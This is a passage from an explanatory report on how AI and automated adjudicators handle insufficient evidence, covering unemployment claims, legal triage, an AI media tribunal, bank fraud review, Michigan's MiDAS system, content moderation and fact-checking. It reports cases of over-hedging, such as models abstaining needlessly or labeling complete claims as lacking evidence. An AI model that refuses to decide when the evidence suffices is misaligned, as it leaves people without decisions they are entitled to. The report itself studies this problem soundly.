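A larger doubt is that the gaps in the test may be easier to spot than those in real files. The researchers made them by deleting facts from complete scenarios. That makes the right answer certain, because the question writer knows what is missing. But it also means that a fact the guide requires is plainly absent, which is what SPEC is built to detect. Afane and colleagues acknowledge that real files are messier, with ambiguous statements, conflicting accounts and facts whose relevance is disputed. Magesh and colleagues give the example of a claimant who mentions staffing and safety worries in passing, which might or might not amount to a good reason for quitting. Because the file includes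 some information on the point, a checklist could easily mark it satisfied.

Claimants and employers routinely give conflicting accounts, and Colorado's adjudicators must investigate when they do. The benchmark mainly tests how systems handle missing information, so it reveals little about how well SPEC's rule on conflicting accounts works. Testing the rule properly would take real case files. Other agencies can repeat the existing test only in part, because Afane and colleagues released the questions and code but could not release the department's guide.

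### How often human adjudicators ask for more

More than half of the benchmark's cases are inconclusive. Afane and colleagues argue that this share is, if anything, too low, because human adjudicators in another study sought more facts in 87 percent of claims. They infer that SPEC's advantage would be even larger in practice.

The 87 percent comes from a trial by Magesh and colleagues in the same department. Eight adjudicators reviewed 200 old claims, with four adjudicators reviewing each claim. They could either draft follow-up questions or indicate that the file was sufficient. In alternate weeks they had an AI tool that suggested topics and drafted questions. They followed up in 87 percent of claims both with and without the tool.

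This is good evidence that a first file is usually incomplete, at least for the claims in the trial. In all 200, the worker had quit, which raises questions about motive that an undisputed layoff doesn't. The researchers also chose the claims partly by whether the original adjudicator had followed up. The participants were not a random selection of staff, and they worked without the pressure of a backlog. Nobody checked whether each inquiry was necessary to reach the right result. The figure therefore shouldn't be used as a target for how often an AI adjudicator returns inconclusive.

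The inference about SPEC is also weaker than it seems, because it depends on the baseline. If 87 percent of claims were inconclusive and the accuracy rates stayed the same, SPEC would get about 89 percent of all claims right and Sonnet 4.5 with the standard prompt about 18 percent, so SPEC's advantage over that baseline would grow. But GPT 5.2 with the detailed instructions would get 87 percent right, and its gap to SPEC would shrink from nine points to two. A program that marked every file "inconclusive" without reading it would also get 87 percent. When most files are incomplete, returning "inconclusive" too often hardly lowers overall accuracy, so an agency has to look at complete and incomplete claims separately.

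The trial also bears on the step after an inconclusive verdict, when someone has to write follow-up questions. The AI tool saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which is indistinguishable from zero, and reviewers who didn't know which drafts had used it showed no clear preference overall. It seemed to help two adjudicators, who reported that it often raised topics they would have missed. Magesh and colleagues suggest moving such a tool to the application form, where it could spot a missing fact while the claimant is still typing. That would be the easiest time to get the fact, since nobody would have to send a letter or wait for a reply.

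### When people describe their own legal problems

Legal triage is the first assessment of someone's problem, to work out whether they have a claim and what to do next. There is often no official form, and the file contains only what the person thought to mention.

In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much people leave out when they describe a case to a legal assistant. Sixteen students, half of them studying law, read the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each, then wrote to the assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff. Each case depended on two key details. The law students included both details in 79 percent of their messages, compared with 56 percent for the other students, although the messages were of similar length. The study was small and partly a memory test, but the results fit the obvious explanation that people omit facts because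 they don't know the facts matter.

The researchers gave the incomplete messages to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. In one, a farmer had taken a neighbor's sheep after it ate his crops. The police mediated and both sides signed a document. Days later the neighbor carried off 500 bundles of his cornstalks. Kimi-K2.5's reply was that he could "absolutely" sue for the 4,500 yuan they were worth. The reply included no question about the terms of the document, which might have given the neighbor the cornstalks.

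The three models predicted a verdict in 34 to 41 percent of replies and said the information was inadequate in only 4 to 7 percent. The second figure slightly understates how well they did, because in another 27 to 35 percent they gave general advice that covered the possibilities, such as who owes a laborer his wages if the boss hired him and who owes them if the foreman did. Zhang and colleagues rank this below stating that facts are missing, but it may be more useful to a laborer who signed an agreement and can't remember what was in it.

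For the main benchmark, the researchers turned 432 court judgments into pairs of consultations, one complete and one lacking facts that had decided the case. They tested newer models with a prompt that told them to ask a question when crucial details were missing. Claude Opus 5 was best at telling the two versions apart, scoring 0.72 out of 1 on a measure that weights complete and incomplete consultations equally. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.71 and 0.70. The prompt deliberately favors asking too much over asking too little, so part of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from asking when no question was needed. Even when required to ask a question, Claude Opus 5 failed to produce a useful one in 26 percent of the incomplete consultations, given two attempts at each.

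Follow-up questions improved the models' predictions only when they recovered the decisive facts. The researchers scored how well each model's predictions matched the court's verdicts, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning chance. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 from the incomplete consultation alone and 0.65 from the complete one. It scored 0.56 after a dialogue that recovered the decisive facts, but 0.39 after one that missed them, which was worse than asking nothing. The other two models tested showed the same pattern. An inconclusive verdict that requests the wrong information may therefore do harm beyond wasting a letter, because the irrelevant reply makes an incomplete file look complete. However, the consultations and the clients' answers were synthetic, and real clients may be less cooperative or may know more than a judgment records.

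Legal work also requires checking whether a cited case supports the point a lawyer wants to make. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, used 5,314 passages from American court opinions, each with five candidates for the holding, which is what the cited court decided. In 1,670 of them, he replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. Models could always answer that none of the five was right, but six general-purpose language models still picked a wrong holding in 38 to 86 percent of the altered passages. These were mostly inexpensive models at low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better.

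Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option and write no text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30 percent of the altered passages, but it also abstained on 26 percent of the passages where the right holding was present. The language models abstained on less than 8 percent of those passages. Compared with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best language model, Jev avoided about 130 wrong citations in the altered passages but abstained needlessly over 600 more times. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a false citation is than an unnecessary lookup, and Demir knows of no empirical estimate of this for legal research. Accepting Gemini's answer only when a decision model agreed, and sending the rest to a person, halved Gemini's wrong citations.

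Both studies include cases that a model should answer, which are necessary for measuring over-hedging. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a legal test of 144 queries that all lack facts. A model could do well on this test even if it couldn't recognize a complete query.

### An AI tribunal with a third verdict

Arbitration is a harder setting for an inconclusive verdict, because the parties are paying to end their dispute. Objection, a private "AI tribunal" for challenging statements in the media, offered one anyway. It went live on 15 April 2026, according to SAN's *This startup wants AI to police the media*. Its verdict was binding only if all parties agreed to arbitration. If the author declined to take part, Objection still published the verdict.

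The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* (2026) describes the procedure. Anyone could file an objection for $2,500 to $5,000. Human investigators collected evidence and invited the journalist to reply. An AI system then judged the claim, ranking documents and other primary sources highest and untraceable anonymous sources lowest.

Objection's help page, *Understanding the Verdict Categories*, lists three outcomes: "False", "True" and "Indeterminable (Insufficient Evidence)". The third applies when the evidence is too thin or too conflicting for a clear conclusion. This is close to a proper inconclusive verdict, but it overlaps with "True", which combines two different findings, that the article was accurate and that the objection lacked sufficient evidence. If a challenger submits almost no evidence, the definitions would allow either verdict.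 The choice matters to the article's author because a "True" verdict improves their public credibility rating.

"Indeterminable" also covers cases where someone submitted too little evidence, where sources contradict each other, and where the claim is inherently hard to verify. Only the last is a reason to stop looking. Every verdict came with its reasoning, an assessment of each claim and piece of evidence, and a transcript of the AI's deliberation. The help page doesn't mention a list of evidence that would settle the matter or a way to reopen the case. Used this way, "indeterminable" resembles Scotland's "not proven" verdict.

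It could still have protected some journalists. A reporter who relies on a confidential source often can't supply the missing evidence without exposing that person. If the source's account is the only evidence, a verdict of "False" would punish the reporter because nobody else can see that evidence, and "Indeterminable" would be more accurate.

One open case had a gap in the evidence that was much easier to close. It concerned a report in *The Mirror*, a British newspaper, that Amazon staff had to work around a dead colleague. *The Mirror* had taken the story from another outlet, *The Western Edge*. The Intercept found that Objection's evidence included other articles repeating the story, but not the original. Any verdict at that point should have been inconclusive, with a note to read the original article. Objection took its site down in late May, and its founder, Aron D'Souza, said customers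 wanted more complex investigations and the team was retooling.

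## Fraud review

A fraud alert usually concerns a pending payment, so the bank has to decide what to do with the payment before anyone knows whether it is fraudulent.

### One alert from score to verdict

Suppose someone uses a phone the bank hasn't seen before to send €2,400 from a customer's account at 21:40 on a Friday, to a payee added ten minutes earlier. A scoring model estimates a 70 percent chance of fraud and raises an alert. The file holds the amount, the time, the payee's account number, two years of past payments and any earlier alerts, but nothing that shows who made the payment or why.

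If a thief took over the account, the customer didn't make the payment. In a scam, she made it herself because somebody deceived her. In a dispute, she paid willingly but now disagrees with the seller. Usually only she can explain what she thought the payment was for. The receiving bank can find out who owns the other account and whether anyone else has complained about it. Her phone company can check whether somebody moved her number to a new SIM card that afternoon. The bank should call her first, on a number it had before the new phone appeared.

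Some banks already give part of this work to language models. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a deployed agent that questions customers over several turns, sorts their cases into fraud, scam and dispute, and passes them on. Its developers had no labelled chat logs to test it on, so they combined operational data with simulated customers. Simulated customers may be easier to sort than real ones, since a real scam victim can be sure that the payment was genuine.

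For money-laundering alerts, *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) adds a check that identifies which missing corroboration would change the recommendation. This is very close to naming an evidence gap, and an analyst can follow up on it, for example with a phone call. The paper argues that language models help mainly by supporting investigators' decisions in a form auditors can follow, and less by classifying alerts better.

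An agent that searches for evidence also has to interpret a search that finds nothing. If the receiving bank has no complaints about the payee, the account may be legitimate, or somebody may have opened it that morning. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) addresses this problem for computer-security alerts. In its system, one agent collects evidence and proposes a verdict of true or false positive, citing its evidence and stating its confidence. The agent must distinguish evidence of harmless activity from an empty search result. The system then challenges the proposal in a separate context, and a judge agent either decides or orders another round.

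The weak point for a bank is the search budget. Once the first agent has used it up, it must still choose between true and false positive, and its forced answer has the same format as a voluntary one. A bank that copies the design should record which answers were forced. In *AMLBench* (2026), which tests how agents trace funds through real blockchain laundering incidents, an investigation ends when the model stops calling tools and submits a valid result, so a model that accepts too little evidence can end the investigation early.

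The bank still has to decide what to do with the €2,400 in the meantime. If the payment was a theft and the bank releases it, the money may be gone within minutes, but if it was a deposit on a flat and the bank holds it, the customer may lose the flat by Monday. An inconclusive verdict therefore needs an interim action, which the operator should choose separately. For this payment, it might be sensible to hold the money for a few hours while someone calls the customer, and to send her a message explaining what would release it. If the payment were €30, the bank should probably let it through.

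### How Michigan turned silence into fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency opened a new computer system, MiDAS, to claimants in October 2013. According to Afane and colleagues, its designers hadn't equipped it to detect when information was insufficient. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how the system worked, taking the facts from the claimants' complaint.

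A claimant's right to benefits depends on what they earned in each week. When MiDAS had only a quarterly total, it spread the money evenly over the quarter. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost her job, and truthfully reported no earnings for the other eight, MiDAS would divide $6,500 by 13 and attribute $500 of unreported pay to every week she claimed. The missing evidence was her weekly pay, which her employer could have supplied.

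Fraud also requires intent, so MiDAS sent claimants multiple-choice questions, such as whether they had intentionally given false information, without explaining what had raised the suspicion. It posted the questions to online accounts that many people no longer used, since some claims were up to six years old. If someone didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS found fraud by default. If the worker had drawn $300 a week, the state would demand the $2,400 back and add a fourfold penalty of $9,600. Afane and colleagues report that at least one person took her own life after the agency assessed $50,000 in penalties.

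The complaint was one side's account, but after years of discovery, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit also recounted in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) that failing to return the questionnaire led to a fraud finding. Not replying is very weak evidence of fraud when most people haven't seen the question. Suppose 15 percent of flagged claimants are dishonest, and 95 percent of them fail to reply, compared with 90 percent of the honest ones. Not replying then raises the chance of fraud from 15 percent to just under 16.

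A February 2016 state audit found that judges upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings appealed to them, compared with 21 percent of the agency's other decisions (FOX 17, *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*, 2016). People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so that figure may exaggerate the error rate. But the state later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed. In *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the Michigan Talent Investment Agency reported that it had reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone, or about 34,000 findings, although some people had more than one. An earlier review of 22,427 cases had found an error rate of 93 percent, according to the Associated Press (2017).

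In most of the reversed cases, the state still thought the claimant had been overpaid but found no intent to defraud. Whether those cases were fraud depended on what the claimant had known or meant, which a computer couldn't determine by comparing wage records.

The review also covered 22,589 findings in which an investigator had taken some part, and the state reversed 44 percent of those. Partway through, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gave reasons for the first 6,872 of these reversals:

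| Reason for reversal | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged quarterly wages | 72 |
| The claimant supplied new information once contacted | 15 |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5 |
| There was no overpayment | 5 |
| An appeal judge had sent the case back | 0.5 |

In the first three rows, which make up almost 95 percent of the reversals, the agency lacked a fact when it made its original decision. In the largest group, it often still lacked that fact at the time of reversal, because employers were slow to provide weekly figures. The agency reversed those findings for lack of proof, without learning whether the claimant had worked in the weeks in question.

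In the meantime, the agency could take a person's money, as it did with Grant Bauserman. It demanded $19,910 from him in December 2014. He protested on time and sent information, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before anyone had resolved his protest. In September it reviewed what he had sent, declared its own findings "null and void", and later returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that he and others could sue the state for damages for violating their right to due process. A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The settlement covered only people whom the agency had made to pay without a chance to be heard, as Michigan Public reported in *Judge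 OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

The federal claimants did worse. By 2023 four remained in the appeal, and discovery had shown that each had received notices and a chance to appeal before losing any money. The Sixth Circuit held that two agency supervisors were immune because no clearly established law forbade the procedures used on the four claimants. It expressly left open whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

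The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The Michigan Legislature's *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982* (2016) then barred any fraud finding based solely on a discrepancy found by computer. An employee must examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was intentional. To establish fraud from unreported earnings, the agency must also have the employer's weekly wage figures. The agency agreed to keep delaying collection while an appeal is pending, according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

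The rule on weekly wages is probably the best part of the reform because it specifies the fact that is needed and forbids a finding without it. Adding a person to the process doesn't ensure that anyone obtains that fact, as the 44 percent reversal rate shows.

An agency can also pay too readily. A later state audit found more than $245 million in payments on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). Some recipients were in prison, which the agency could also have learned from someone else's records.

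### Which alerts should get a reviewer

Sending every doubtful case to a human reviewer works only if there are enough reviewers. When there aren't, an operator can use learning to defer, a method in which the system either decides a case itself or passes it to a particular reviewer.

For each alert, the system estimates the expected loss from its own best verdict and from sending the case to each reviewer, given that reviewer's record on similar cases. If the reviewers had unlimited time, every alert would go wherever its expected loss was lowest. Because each reviewer has a daily limit, the system has to choose the assignments for all the alerts together. If ℓ(i, j) is the expected loss when j handles alert i, and j = 0 stands for the system itself, the aim is to minimize the sum of ℓ(i, j) over the day's alerts without giving any reviewer j more than C_j of them. *Cost-Sensitive Learning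 to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) criticizes earlier methods for ignoring these limits and proposes DeCCaF, which optimizes the assignments as a whole.

Suppose the bank gets 1,000 alerts a day and its staff can review 100. As in the coat claims, a wrong accusation costs 100, a missed fraud costs 20 and a review costs 5, which includes the cost of the reviewer's own errors. Clearing an alert means releasing the payment.

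| Alerts | Chance of fraud | Best automatic verdict | Its expected loss | Loss avoided by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2% | Clear | 0.4 | −4.6 |
| 250 | 30% | Clear | 6 | 1 |
| 100 | 70% | Clear | 14 | 9 |
| 50 | 97% | Block | 3 | −2 |

Review is worth its cost for 350 alerts, but there are only 100 slots. All 100 should go to the alerts at 70 percent, which avoids a loss of 900 a day. If the bank instead started with the highest scores, it would use 50 slots on payments it could safely block, reach only half of the alerts at 70 percent, and avoid a loss of only 350.

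Now suppose that 60 of the 100 chosen alerts are transfers and 40 are card purchases, and that two reviewers can take 50 each. The senior reviewer's errors cost an average of 1 per transfer and 2 per card purchase, while the junior's cost 2 and 6. If the senior takes all 40 card purchases and 10 transfers, the errors cost 190 in total. If she takes 50 transfers instead, they cost 310, because assigning an alert to her rather than the junior saves 4 on a card purchase but only 1 on a transfer.

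Researchers can test such methods on *FiFAR* (2023), which builds on an existing dataset of a million synthetic bank account applications generated from real, anonymized ones. *FiFAR* adds simulated reviewers' predictions for each application and limits on how many cases each reviewer can handle, so researchers can compare assignment methods on the same cases. But a method that does well with simulated reviewers might do worse with real staff, who get tired. False alarms are serious because they can leave people without an account or credit, and models trained on the underlying data raise more false alarms about clients aged 50 and over.

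Deferral in *FiFAR* also differs from an inconclusive verdict. A decision-maker can only accept or reject an application, so deferral brings in another judge but no new evidence. In real fraud review, much of a reviewer's value comes from gathering new evidence by phone. Suppose that in 40 of the 100 alerts at 70 percent, the customer has already answered every question and the receiving bank won't reply. A reviewer would spend 3 in time and delay on each and then clear it anyway, which reduces the day's saving from 900 to 420. Giving those 40 slots to alerts at 30 percent whose missing facts can still be obtained raises the saving to 580. The bank therefore needs to know which missing facts can still be obtained before it allocates its reviewers.

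### What fraud records leave out

In the original example, the bank releases 250 payments at 30 percent without a review because it is short of staff. The evidence on them is still inconclusive. But if the bank's software closes unreviewed alerts as "cleared", a model later trained on those records will treat each payment as legitimate unless somebody reports it as fraud.

About 75 of them are fraudulent. Suppose customers report 45 and never notice or never report the other 30. The records then show a fraud rate of 18 percent instead of 30. At the costs above, the system should clear an alert outright when the chance of fraud is below 25 percent. A model retrained on these records would therefore start to return "no fraud" for the kind of payment it used to return as inconclusive. It would look well calibrated on the bank's data, and no such alert would reach a reviewer.

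Blocking payments hides the opposite error, because the bank can't observe whether a payment it refused would have turned out to be fraudulent. Suppose the bank blocks 50 payments a day that the model scores as 97 percent likely to be fraud, but only 80 percent of them are. Ten honest customers a day lose a payment, while the bank's records may count all 50 as fraud. Account applications raise the same problem, since a bank never sees how a rejected applicant would have used the account.

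Some wrongly blocked customers will complain, but a lack of complaints doesn't confirm a verdict. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases, and another 62,784 were never appealed. A model trained to treat those unappealed findings as correct would have learned MiDAS's mistakes, including the rule that silence means fraud. The later reversals would also be imperfect labels, because many record only that an employer never sent weekly wage data.

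Leaving unresolved cases out of the training data doesn't solve this. Of the 250 released payments, only the 45 that customers reported have a known outcome, so a training set of those alone would have a fraud rate of 100 percent.

A better remedy is to investigate a random sample. The bank could move 10 of its 100 daily slots from the alerts at 70 percent to 10 payments picked at random from the 250. Each would count 25 times in training, to represent the payments that nobody checked. This costs the bank 8 per slot, or 80 a day, by the figures in the table. After 30 days it would have 300 investigated payments, enough to estimate the fraud rate to within about five percentage points and so to tell 30 percent from 18. The bank could sample blocked payments in the same way by calling the customers.

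Some sampled cases will stay unresolved even after a call. The bank should record them as inconclusive, and keep that verdict and what it did with the money in separate fields.

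## Content moderation

A user of a social network reports a comment that reads "You're dead on Saturday." The network bans threats of violence. An AI adjudicator that sees only those four words can't tell whether they are a threat, so it should return inconclusive.

The thread might settle whether the comment is a threat, for example by showing that it answers a photograph of new football boots, two days before the writer and the recipient play each other. Their relationship might also settle it, since friends who joke every day mean something different by the words than a man whose ex-partner blocked him last month. In some places, "you're dead" is an ordinary way to say that you expect to win. The network already stores the thread and the record of who blocked whom, so it should put both in the file before the adjudicator sees the case. Someone who knows how people there talk has to explain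 the local meaning.

Suppose a man posts a video of himself skateboarding down a closed mountain road at 70 km/h, with the caption "best day of my life". The network bans "encouraging dangerous activities". Nobody disputes the facts, but the rule could cover every video that makes a dangerous activity look fun, or only those that urge viewers to try it. As with the late parcel, more evidence would not help, so the system should give the verdict under each reading and send the video to the people who write the policy.

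A vague rule can also make it hard to know which facts are missing. The Oversight Board (2022), which reviews Meta's decisions on posts, considered a post that Facebook had removed as a veiled threat. It recommended that Facebook publish its criteria for such threats, covering the user's intent and identity, the audience and the wider context. Each criterion gives an adjudicator a fact to look for. Criteria don't end all disagreement, though, and the Board supported restoring that post by a majority rather than unanimously.

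### When context changes the verdict

In a case from Peru, Meta left up an altered image of a well-known human rights defender with blood dripping down her face. The user who shared it belonged to La Resistencia, a group that targets journalists and activists with intimidation and violence. The image alone might pass for crude political criticism, but the Oversight Board's *Human Rights Defender in Peru Case Raises Concerns About Veiled Threats* describes the post, read in its whole context, as a veiled threat.

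Engadget's *In its first Threads case, Meta’s Oversight Board asked for clarity* describes a case from Japan in which context instead favored keeping a post up. A Meta reviewer removed the post, which was about a political leader, as a threat, and a second reviewer agreed on appeal. The Board overruled both because such strong language is not unusual on Japanese social media and the user meant it as criticism of alleged corruption. A second review adds little if both reviewers lack the same local knowledge.

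The Board addressed this problem in February 2026, after two cases in which users aimed monkey emojis at Black people. It recommended that Meta send posts to reviewers with the right linguistic and regional expertise, according to CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism. An AI adjudicator that returns inconclusive can help with this by naming the language and region the reviewer needs to know.

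Sometimes the missing fact is in the post itself. Meta's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026) describes a video of a person holding a bucket of water near people with severe burns after a gas truck explosion in Mexico City. The caption reads, "Mistakes you should not make." Only the audio explains the mistake, which is that the water would have introduced bacteria to the burns. A system that checks the images and the caption but not the sound would be judging the post on incomplete evidence.

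The Board handled the video in a summary decision. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* (2026) explains that summary decisions cover posts on which Meta reversed its original decision after the Board raised them. They are useful examples of how moderation goes wrong, but they can't show how often it does, because they include only errors that Meta has acknowledged.

### Posts with more than one defensible label

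Companies often choose an AI moderator by checking how well its labels match those of human raters. This check can go wrong on posts like the skateboard video, where a careful rater could defend either label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It can come from missing context or an incomplete definition of what raters should look for.

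Most rating forms use forced choice, so the rater must pick one label. Suppose half the raters mark the skateboard video as a violation and half as allowed. The totals would be the same whether the raters firmly disagreed or all thought both labels were reasonable and picked one at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice ratings can't reveal the underlying judgments unless the form tells raters what to do when several labels fit.

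This distorts the choice of a model. For example, a company might compare two models on 100 posts, of which 70 are clear and 30 could reasonably get either label. When forced to choose, the human raters mark all 30 ambiguous posts as allowed. Model A also marks them as allowed, but doesn't identify them as ambiguous, and it gets 62 of the clear posts right. Model B gets all 70 clear posts right and identifies the other 30 as ambiguous, but marks them as violations when forced to choose. Model A matches the human labels on 92 posts and model B on 70, so the company picks A. But if the company wants to remove every post that could reasonably count as a violation, A makes the right decision on only 62 posts and B on all 100.

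The alternative to forced choice is a response set, in which the rater marks every label that could reasonably apply. Guerdan and colleagues compared the two approaches using nine commercial language models and 11 rating tasks. Selecting a model by forced choice gave results up to 31 percent worse than selecting it by response sets. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh under forced choice on a task about toxic comments. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Sonnet's decisions were 30 percent less consistent with the human ones.

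These rankings depend on an assumption about the human raters. The existing datasets held only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often a rater who chose "not toxic", for example, would also have accepted "toxic". They tried a range of values based on the models' own rates, which they measured by asking each model the same questions ten times in both formats. On one task, judging whether summaries were fluent, the models' rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.53, which is direct evidence that models differ in how they handle such cases. The harm from forced choice is less certain, because when the assumed human rate was below about 0.2 to 0.3, a measure that compares the full distribution of forced-choice labels did nearly as well as response sets.

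Collecting both kinds of rating for just 100 items recovered almost all of the benefit. Guerdan and colleagues also suggest adding a "Maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both "Yes" and "No" are reasonable. A form used to train or test an adjudicator needs two such options, one for missing context and one for an unclear policy, because a single "Maybe" would not distinguish the comment about Saturday from the skateboard video.

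### "Not enough evidence" in fact-checking

Fact-checkers already have a label for inconclusive cases. AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims from fact-checking articles, has four labels: "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence", and "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking". "Not enough evidence" means the available evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim.

The fourth label covers both conflicting accounts, which are an evidence gap, and cherry-picking, which is not always one. One of the benchmark's examples is a claim that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007, then rose in 2018. The sources don't contradict each other, and a reviewer could reach a verdict that the claim is misleading.

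Researchers have run two public competitions on AVeriTeC. In the first, the winning system scored 63 percent, but most of the top systems did much better on supported and refuted claims than on the other two labels, according to *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024). The second used new claims and a different measure of evidence, so its scores aren't comparable. It also required open models that ran on a single graphics processor and took no more than a minute per claim on average. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, report these results for the seven teams, where 1 is a perfect score:

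| Correct label | Share of claims (%) | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 22.2 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Refuted | 71.9 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Not enough evidence | 4.2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Conflicting or cherry-picking | 1.7 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Four of the seven teams scored zero on "not enough evidence", and the best team got about four of the 42 claims with that label right. Some systems never used the label. The teams had little incentive to use it, since getting every such claim right would have added only 4.2 percentage points to the total, while leaning towards "refuted" helped on almost three-quarters of the claims.

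The scoring rule explains part of the poor result. A system earned credit only if its evidence covered more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence. A system could therefore search elsewhere, correctly conclude that the evidence was insufficient, and still score zero.

A smaller human evaluation avoids this problem. The evaluators, most of them from the competing teams, read 198 sets of evidence that the systems had retrieved and gave their own verdicts. When they judged the evidence insufficient, the systems had still answered "supported" or "refuted" 70 percent of the time. The systems rarely made the opposite error, answering "not enough evidence" in 2 percent of the cases the evaluators judged supported and 6 percent of those they judged refuted.

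When FZIGOT's system reached a verdict of "not enough evidence", it wrote new questions and searched again, up to a fixed limit. Its score on that label was the second best, but only 0.07. EFC's system assigned the two rarer labels using a numerical measure of text similarity rather than a language model, and scored zero on both. Similarity is a poor test of whether evidence is sufficient, because a page can discuss a claim at length without settling it.

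Newer systems can also err in the other direction. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) found that one pipeline had labeled 34 supported or refuted claims as lacking evidence, even though 33 of them came with complete evidence.

The benchmark probably contains fewer undecidable claims than a platform's queue. It starts from articles that fact-checkers chose to write, and its annotators discard a claim if they can't agree on a verdict after two rounds.

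### What to do with an undecided post

A platform must decide what to do with a post while the verdict is inconclusive. It can leave the post up, remove it, or limit its reach, for example by no longer recommending it. Each choice has consequences before anyone reaches a verdict.

Suppose a post warns that a town's tap water is contaminated, and the water company hasn't yet released its test results. If the warning is false, leaving it up does 4 units of harm a day through needless alarm, limiting it does 1, and removing it does none. If the warning is true, leaving it up does no harm, limiting it does 3, and removing it does 10, because people keep drinking the water. The expected daily harm is then:

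| Chance that the warning is false | Leave up | Limit | Remove | Best choice for now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 7.0 | Leave up |
| 70% | 2.8 | 1.6 | 3.0 | Limit |
| 95% | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 | Remove |

The verdict is inconclusive in all three rows, because the test results could still change it. Only the best interim action differs.

Limiting a post doesn't always reduce the harm. If the comment about Saturday is a real threat, hiding it from strangers doesn't protect the person who receives it. If the platform hides it from her too, she could miss a warning she needs.

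The harm also depends on how long the review takes. The post in the Japanese case waited three weeks for its first review, which probably mattered little because it had no likes. A rumor about tap water could reach most of a town in an afternoon. A platform that has too few reviewers to check every post should start with the ones that are spreading quickly or could get someone hurt.

Removal can do lasting damage too. In the Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (September 2026), two users appealed Meta's removal of videos they had posted on Instagram to raise awareness. Restoring such a video after a wrongful removal won't bring back the audience it would have had while the events were news.

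### Explanations and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act treats a limit on a post's reach as a restriction that the platform must explain. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), the platform must give the author a clear statement of reasons by the date the restriction starts, "regardless of why or how it was imposed", with exceptions such as for high-volume commercial spam. The statement must give the facts the platform relied on and, where applicable, how long the restriction lasts and whether the platform used automated means. A platform that limits the tap-water post while it waits for test results must therefore explain the limit before it reaches a final verdict. A well-written inconclusive verdict already contains much of that explanation.

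The platform must also handle the report in a timely and diligent way and tell the person who reported the post what it decided. An inconclusive verdict with no deadline would be hard to reconcile with this duty.

Both the author and the person who reported the post have at least six months to appeal, free of charge. The platform must decide appeals "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and can't rely on automated means alone. It can fully automate the original decision as long as it discloses this. Small companies are exempt from the appeal rules unless they run a very large platform.

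Lawyers can disagree about whether the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a person to read every appeal. In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that it requires human supervision of the appeals system as a whole. They cite the Act's use of the word "supervision" and an explanatory recital that calls for human review of complaint-handling "systems". They also doubt that reading every appeal would work, because YouTube alone removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and overworked moderators tend to approve whatever the software decided. They would rather have well-trained experts study representative samples of decisions and correct the system's recurring errors.

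The legal argument is plausible but not conclusive, because the ban on relying solely on automated means applies to "the decisions" on complaints, which could mean each individual decision. The practical argument is strong for the skateboard video. If a hundred moderators each interpret the unclear rule, similar videos will get different verdicts, whereas a policy expert can settle the question once for all such videos.

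It is weaker for the comment about Saturday. The writer might explain in his appeal that the recipient is his brother-in-law and that they play football together, which could be the fact the file lacked. An expert who reviews a sample of decisions will probably never see his case. As an exception, Griffin and Stallman think people who lose their whole account should generally be able to reach a human. Platforms could make another exception for appeals that supply a fact the adjudicator had named as missing, since a person may need to check whether it is true.

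## Medical triage

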